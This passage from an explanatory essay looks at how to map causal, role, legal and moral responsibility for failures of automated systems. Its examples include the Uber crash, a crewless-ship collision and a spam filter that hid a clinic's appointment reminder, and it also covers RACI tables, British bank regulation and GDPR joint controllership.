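A mediator passes on or changes what the agent does. Power steering, for example, turns a driver's movements into the angle of the wheels. The principal receives information from this chain, but no arrow leads from the principal back to it, because investigations and punishments happen outside the technical system.

To apply the pattern, a designer chooses an event such as a collision, identifies the people and organisations that might have to answer for it, and checks whether a chain leads from each of them to the event. If the pattern is missing, the designer has to change the system or choose another definition of accountability. The choice matters because Lindberg's definition, for example, separates punishing an agent for refusing to explain from punishing it for what it did. Under that definition, a mail company that frankly explained why it lost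 the clinic's reminder might have met its obligation.

Kacianka and Pretschner test the method on the Uber crash in Arizona, using simple true-or-false equations. If the safety driver can take over at any time, the equation is:

car avoids the pedestrian = software acts OR Volvo's brake acts OR driver acts

Any one of the three could have prevented the crash, but none acted, so all three failures to act count as causes. In a design that gives the driver no control, the driver is not a cause.

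However, their equations use one variable for everything Uber does. When it is true, Uber disables Volvo's brake, but Uber's own software also steers the car to safety. The equations therefore cannot describe the actual crash, in which Uber had disabled the brake and its software failed as well. Separating the two decisions solves the problem:

car avoids the pedestrian = software acts OR (Volvo fitted a brake AND Uber left it on) OR driver acts

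Volvo fitted the car with an automatic brake, which Uber switched off. The crash would still have happened if Volvo had not fitted the brake, so Volvo's decision was not a cause. If Uber had left the brake switched on, the car would probably have stopped. Two separate decisions by Uber were therefore causes, and a map that gave the company a single box could miss one of them.

Designers can use such diagrams before anyone builds the system. Accountability is easiest to assign in the design that gives the driver no control, because Uber is the only party left. But Kacianka and Pretschner note that a manufacturer may prefer to keep a person in the loop, because the manufacturer is then not clearly accountable for the machine's wrong decisions. A regulator who saw the diagram in advance could ask what the driver's actual role was.

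The diagrams also help engineers decide which data to keep. If something cannot influence the outcome, they don't need to record it, which saves money and can protect privacy. To explain the clinic's lost reminder, a mail company would need to know the sender's complaint rate and the threshold on that day, but not the religion of the people who flagged the newsletter.

### "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O"

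The York proposal is the most developed, and covers more than causes. In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) build every statement about responsibility from the formula "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". An actor can be an individual, an institution or an AI-based system. An occurrence can be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence, such as an injury. An asterisk marks a machine's decisions, actions and omissions to distinguish them from people's.

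The words "is responsible for" can have any of the four senses derived from Hart. Porter and colleagues give each sense its own test:

| Sense | Test | Can an AI system be responsible in this sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The actor was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the occurrence | Yes |
| Role | The task or duty is clear, suits the context, is achievable and does not conflict with the actor's other duties | For tasks only |
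| Legal (negligence) | The actor owed a duty of care and breached it, and the breach caused harm of a kind the duty covers | No |
| Moral | The actor was a cause, could have chosen otherwise and could have foreseen the result | No |

The causal test works well when many people contribute. Suppose again that 400 people flag a newsletter and that 300 flags are enough to block the sender. No single flag was decisive. But each flag belongs to some group of 300 that would have been enough to block the sender, and the other 299 would not have been enough without it. Every flag is therefore a cause. The test does not rank the causes, and Porter and colleagues leave open how much weight each should have.

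They distinguish being answerable for an action from being blameworthy for it. An actor that meets the conditions in the table can fairly be asked for reasons, but deserves blame only if it also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people generally owe each other. By this standard, an engineer who lowered the filter's threshold should be able to explain why, even if the engineer did nothing wrong.

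An AI system can have tasks but no duties. No legal system treats it as a person, and Porter and colleagues argue that it is not a moral agent because it cannot choose to act differently. Other philosophers who agree often cite different reasons, such as a lack of consciousness or understanding. Whichever reason is right, the rule is useful in investigations. If a company writes that its filter "is responsible for" a lost message, this can be recorded in the notation only as a statement about causes or tasks, and investigators have to continue until they reach a person or an institution.

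Porter and colleagues apply the method to an invented collision at sea. An operator on shore is controlling a crewless cargo ship and sees that it is heading towards a crewed vessel. Before the operator can change its course, the connection fails and the ship switches to autonomous mode. Its collision-avoidance system relies partly on cameras, but it is raining heavily and salt has covered the lenses, which nobody has maintained properly. The system fails to identify the other vessel in time. That vessel's crew expect the cargo ship to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions. When they realise it will not, it is too late to get out of the way, and several of them die.

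The analysis begins with a diagram of causes, including the lost connection, the dirty lenses, the manufacturer's decision that the system was safe to install, and the system's failure to classify the vessel. A second diagram adds each party's role, a third adds possible legal liability, and a fourth adds moral responsibility.

The remote operator is the person most likely to be blamed, but could not have sent a signal without a connection, so that omission fails the test for moral responsibility. The operator might have been able to alert the other vessel, however, which adds a new occurrence to the diagram. The ship's owner probably could have foreseen that neglected cameras would make a collision more likely. The manufacturer's position is less certain. It knew that no such system can classify every obstacle, but the investigation would have to establish whether it should have expected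 this weakness to cause deaths.

The legal diagram looks different. Lawyers for the dead sailors' families might find it easier to bring a claim over the cameras than to trace the software's failure to a person. Porter and colleagues assume, for illustration, that a product liability claim against the ship's manufacturer succeeds, and they draw the other possible claims as dashed lines. A court could therefore order the manufacturer to pay even if the owner deserved as much moral blame, and the two diagrams would not contradict each other.

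The example leaves out regulators, legislators and the bodies that certify ships, so a full diagram would be far more crowded. The framework also mostly leaves out to whom each actor is responsible, which is only implicit in duties such as a duty of care. This is a serious omission for a map of who acts for whom. Porter and colleagues treat causing the harm as a necessary condition of legal liability, but an employer can be liable for an employee's negligence even if the employer did nothing to cause the harm. Explaining that liability requires recording that the employee was working for the employer.

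### Mapping roles before an accident

*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) applies the same formula to safety-critical systems, whose failure can harm people or the environment. It concentrates on roles and adds the tasks and resources that go with them. One of its two case studies looks back at the Uber crash. The other considers the future development and clinical use of a system that would help doctors predict which further illnesses a patient with type 2 diabetes might develop.

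The second kind of study is meant to find problems while someone can still fix them. Two people may have the same task, one person may have tasks that conflict, or a necessary task may belong to nobody. Ryan and colleagues also want to find risks that engineers have passed on to the doctor. If developers know that a prediction is unreliable for some patients and expect the doctor to notice, the doctor needs to know this and have time to act on it.

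Some earlier research reviews each relationship using words such as "early", "late" and "never". In the clinic's case, one relationship is the operator's duty to warn a sender about complaints. "Late" would mean the warning arrived after reminders had started going to spam. "Never" is a realistic possibility, because the operator's dashboard may omit data for small senders.

Ryan and colleagues accept that nobody can document every decision that affects safety, but they hope that modelling the main relationships will reveal the worst gaps. Their method suits industries that already have to justify a system's safety in writing. Makers of safety-critical systems typically prepare a "safety assurance case", which argues that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use, whereas mail companies do not usually write one for a spam filter. Lawyers may later use the safety assurance case as evidence,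 and an engineer who can show that they carried out their assigned tasks carefully has some protection against unfair blame.

### A map for the clinic's lost reminder

The table below combines the York group's four senses of responsibility with the principals and forums that their diagrams leave out. It covers one consequence, the patient missing an appointment because the clinic's reminder went to spam. The legal entries are only the most likely positions, since they depend on the country and the contracts.

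| Party | Causal | Role | Legal | Moral | Principal | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient (the patient) | Did not look in the spam folder | None towards others | None | Little, without any warning | None | None |
| People who flagged | Together damaged the clinic's reputation | None for other people's mail | None for honest flags | None for honest flags | None | None |
| Sender (the clinic) | Sent reminders and newsletters from one address | Tell patients about changes | Possible, towards the patient | Some, if it knew that reminders were going missing | The patient | The patient, health regulators and courts |
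| Operator | Pooled the flags and acted on them | Sort mail for account holders | Depends on its terms and local law | Yes, if it should have foreseen the loss and did too little | Account holders | Courts and the regulator |
| Engineers | Chose the signals and their weights | Build and test the filter | Rarely liable in person | Yes, if they knew and could have acted | Operator | Their managers |
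| Filter | Put the reminder in the spam folder | Task only: sort each message | Impossible | Impossible | Operator, in a loose sense | None, so the operator answers for it |
| Regulator | Only if it could have prevented the loss | Enforce the law on consumers and data | Rare | Yes, if it ignored a known problem | Legislature | Legislature and courts |

A list of contributors would include most of the same names, but it would not show that the patient is the principal of both the clinic and the operator. The clinic arranges the patient's care, the operator sorts the patient's mail, and neither works for the other. When the reminder disappears, the clinic can truthfully tell the patient that it sent the message, and the operator can truthfully say that it filtered according to its rules. Only the patient has a relationship with both, and the patient does not know that anything has gone wrong.

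The role column also lists nobody who has to search the spam folders for mail that people wanted. The engineers test the filter, but if they test it against users' flags and corrections, they will miss most of the mistakes that users never notice. A list of contributors cannot show that this task is missing, because it includes only parties that did something.

The clinic's row shows a duty without matching control. The clinic must tell the patient about the new appointment, but it cannot change the filter and may not be able to see its own complaint rate. Under Porter and colleagues' criteria, the duty is reasonable only if the clinic can fulfil it. It probably can, by texting or telephoning, but a duty to get every email into the inbox would be unreasonable.

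The people who flagged the newsletter have causal responsibility but almost no other kind. This is a useful reply to an operator that says its users decided the matter. Requiring people to answer to a forum for their flags would make little sense, since few would press the spam button if they might have to justify it later. It is better to give the operator the duty of deciding how much weight the flags should have.

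Suppose the operator fills the gap in the role column by having an engineer ask a sample of recipients each week whether any messages in their spam folders were wanted, and relax the filter if too many were. This task is clear and achievable, but if the engineer's bonus depends on how much spam the filter blocks, it conflicts with the engineer's other duties. The operator should then give the task to someone else or change the bonus. The new row also needs a forum, such as a senior manager who must read the results and a complaints office that must reply to senders.

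Each kind of harm needs its own map. If the complaint is that the garden centre's mail goes to spam while the bookshop's equally unwelcome mail does not, the consequence is a pattern across thousands of messages, and whether one patient opened a spam folder is irrelevant. The occurrences that matter are the customers' readiness to flag mail and the operator's decision to treat every flag as equally good evidence. The operator could have measured the pattern, which no customer could see, so the duty to look for it belongs in the operator's row. An operator that maps only single lost messages might never assign that duty to anyone.

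### Maps that organisations already use

Many companies divide work with a RACI table, whose letters stand for "responsible", "accountable", "consulted" and "informed". Several people can be responsible for completing a task, but only one person is accountable for it. People who are consulted can influence the decision beforehand, while those who are informed hear about it afterwards. Kacianka and colleagues give the example of a drone lost in bad weather. The pilot who flew it is responsible, the commander who ordered the flight is accountable, and the meteorologists were consulted.

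A RACI table is easy to make, and having one accountable person prevents the usual argument about whose job something was. But the table doesn't include a principal, the party to whom that person must answer. The mail company could fill in every box correctly and still owe the clinic no explanation.

Whether a system fits the RACI pattern also depends on what its diagram includes. Kacianka and colleagues' diagram of the Uber crash included the hiring and training of the safety driver, the manuals that Uber's experts wrote, and the report to the police. They found that the pattern fitted well and that Uber was clearly the accountable party. A year later, Kacianka and Pretschner drew only the parties and devices that could control the car, and concluded that the system could not be accountable in the RACI sense. Each conclusion is correct for its own diagram, but a company that wanted to keep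 its management out of the analysis would prefer the second.

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Since March 2016, British regulation has required banks to give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities and to keep a "management responsibilities map", which shows how those responsibilities fit together and who reports to whom. The rules now also cover insurers and most other financial firms, though many smaller firms do not need a map. If a firm breaks the rules, the regulator can penalise the senior manager in charge of the area concerned, but it must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

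The case of TSB, a British bank, shows how this can work when a supplier is involved. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system run by another company in the same corporate group, and many customers could not use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure the bank supervised the supplier properly. Supervising the supplier was part of Abarca's job even though he did not run it, but no individual had that task in the employer's mail-filter chain.

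Evidence about the wider effects of the British rules is weaker. When the Prudential Regulation Authority surveyed firms for a review it published in 2020, about 95 per cent said the rules had a positive effect on how individuals behaved, but firms have a reason to give their supervisor a favourable answer. The rules also include background checks, standards of conduct and fines, so the survey cannot show how much difference the maps made.

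Article 26 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a map of responsibility when organisations jointly decide why and how to use personal data. The organisations must agree which of them will fulfil each duty under the regulation, and make the essence of this agreement available to the people whose data they use. Those people can exercise their rights against any of the organisations, whatever the agreement provides.

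The CJEU has divided responsibility for personal data by stages. In 2018 it ruled that the owner of a Facebook page shared responsibility with Facebook for data about the page's visitors, though not necessarily equally. In 2019 it ruled that an online clothing shop with Facebook's "Like" button on its website was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending them to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. This is close to Porter and colleagues' approach, in which an actor is responsible for particular occurrences and not for a system as a whole.

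Of these maps, the European one helps outsiders most, because a person with a complaint can approach any of the organisations without first working out which was at fault. It would help the patient more than the clinic, since the right belongs to individuals whose personal data are involved. The British map has the most powerful forum, but firms write it for their regulators rather than their customers.

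### Objections to mapping

#### Maps go out of date

Diakopoulos writes that Google typically changes its search algorithm 500 to 600 times a year, and nobody could redraw a map of responsibility that often. People's roles change too. Guidance on RACI tables distinguishes what a person thinks their role is, what others think it is, and what the person actually does. These come to differ over time, and organisations have to keep reconciling them. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's register of AI systems, similarly treats accountability as an ongoing practice, not something an organisation can achieve once with a technical measure.

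Most changes to software do not change who is responsible for it. A map that makes the vendor responsible for testing a mail filter after every update stays correct however many updates follow. An organisation needs to redraw its map when it changes suppliers, gives the software a new purpose or transfers decision-making power. It should also keep the old versions, so that anyone investigating a failure can see who was responsible for each task at the time.

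#### The strongest party draws the map

Kacianka and colleagues admit that causal modelling is "highly subjective and context sensitive". For example, a mail company could draw a map in which patients have a duty to check their spam folders and the operator has no duty to check anything.

Similarly, after the ruling on Facebook pages, Facebook issued standard terms on how it and the page owners would share responsibility for visitors' data. A small business with a page could hardly negotiate its own terms. Facebook accepted the main responsibility for complying with the law, but Germany's data protection authorities objected in 2019, partly because the terms left decisions about the data to Facebook alone.

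One reply is that critics can more easily dispute a duty assigned to patients on a written map than an assumption that a company never wrote down. Kacianka and colleagues suggest that a regulator could publish the accountability pattern it expects and check whether a company fits it, so the company does not choose its own standard. This works only if the regulator can reject a map. Where no regulator can, the rule in Article 26 is the better safeguard, because it prevents organisations from using their private agreement against the people it affects.

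#### Maps push blame downwards

A map that assigns a reviewer to catch the filter's mistakes makes the reviewer easier to blame. Porter and colleagues discuss the same danger in medicine, where a doctor who follows an AI system's wrong recommendation can become a "liability sink", bearing legal liability for the system's fault. They cite a study that advises hospitals to use only tools that present information rather than make recommendations until lawmakers revise product liability for AI.

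Porter and colleagues' criteria offer some protection, because they test whether a task is fair before anyone judges how well a person performed it. The mail company's reviewers had 24 seconds for each message and could not see how the filter calculated its score. Their task was not achievable, so the fault lies with whoever assigned it. Adensamer and colleagues' condition, that nobody's responsibility should exceed their power to decide, would lead to the same conclusion. The British rules go further by starting with senior managers, although a fine for one chief information officer does not prove that blame generally reaches them.

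Some safety specialists also worry that looking for responsible people makes staff hide their mistakes. NHS England advises patient safety investigators to avoid even the word "cause", because readers associate it with blame. Porter and colleagues reply that causing an incident is never enough to make someone blameworthy, and that investigators who keep cause and blame separate can study causes freely. This is right in principle, but a nurse who finds their name in a diagram may still doubt that managers will respect the distinction. Ryan and colleagues therefore want maps to go with a "just culture", in which people can report incidents without fear of blame.

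Ryan and colleagues reject a more radical view, that responsibility gaps can be welcome because they spare individuals from unfair blame. They argue that if nobody is responsible for a task, the same accident can happen again, and people may still blame whoever was nearest.

#### Maps become paperwork

A map of responsibility would be easy to misuse, because an organisation can fill in a table to satisfy an auditor and then ignore it. The term "accountability" can be misused in a similar way. According to Kacianka and Pretschner, a survey of computer science research found that systems often include some feature that is called accountability without reference to any definition of the term.

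Even a neglected map might affect behaviour for a while. Psychologists who study "felt accountability" find that people's behaviour depends on whether they expect that someone may evaluate it, even if nobody ever does. Kacianka and Pretschner point out that most drivers respect speed limits although speed traps are rare. An engineer whose name is next to "tests for lost mail" may test more carefully for the same reason. But the effect probably depends on occasional real checks, and it cannot help with tasks the map leaves out.

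A company could test its map with a drill. It could send a few hundred harmless appointment reminders to test accounts, make sure the filter diverts some of them, and see who notices. If the person named on the map does not find the problem, or finds it but has no power to change the filter, the map is wrong.

Outsiders need a check that does not depend on the company's own map. Cofone and Strandburg's *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* describes patterns of error that could provide one. If a regulator found that the filter lost far more mail from clinics than from shops, it could presume that the operator owed further disclosure and ask for the map as part of it. The operator would then have to show who was supposed to notice the difference, what that person had reported, and who had decided to do nothing.
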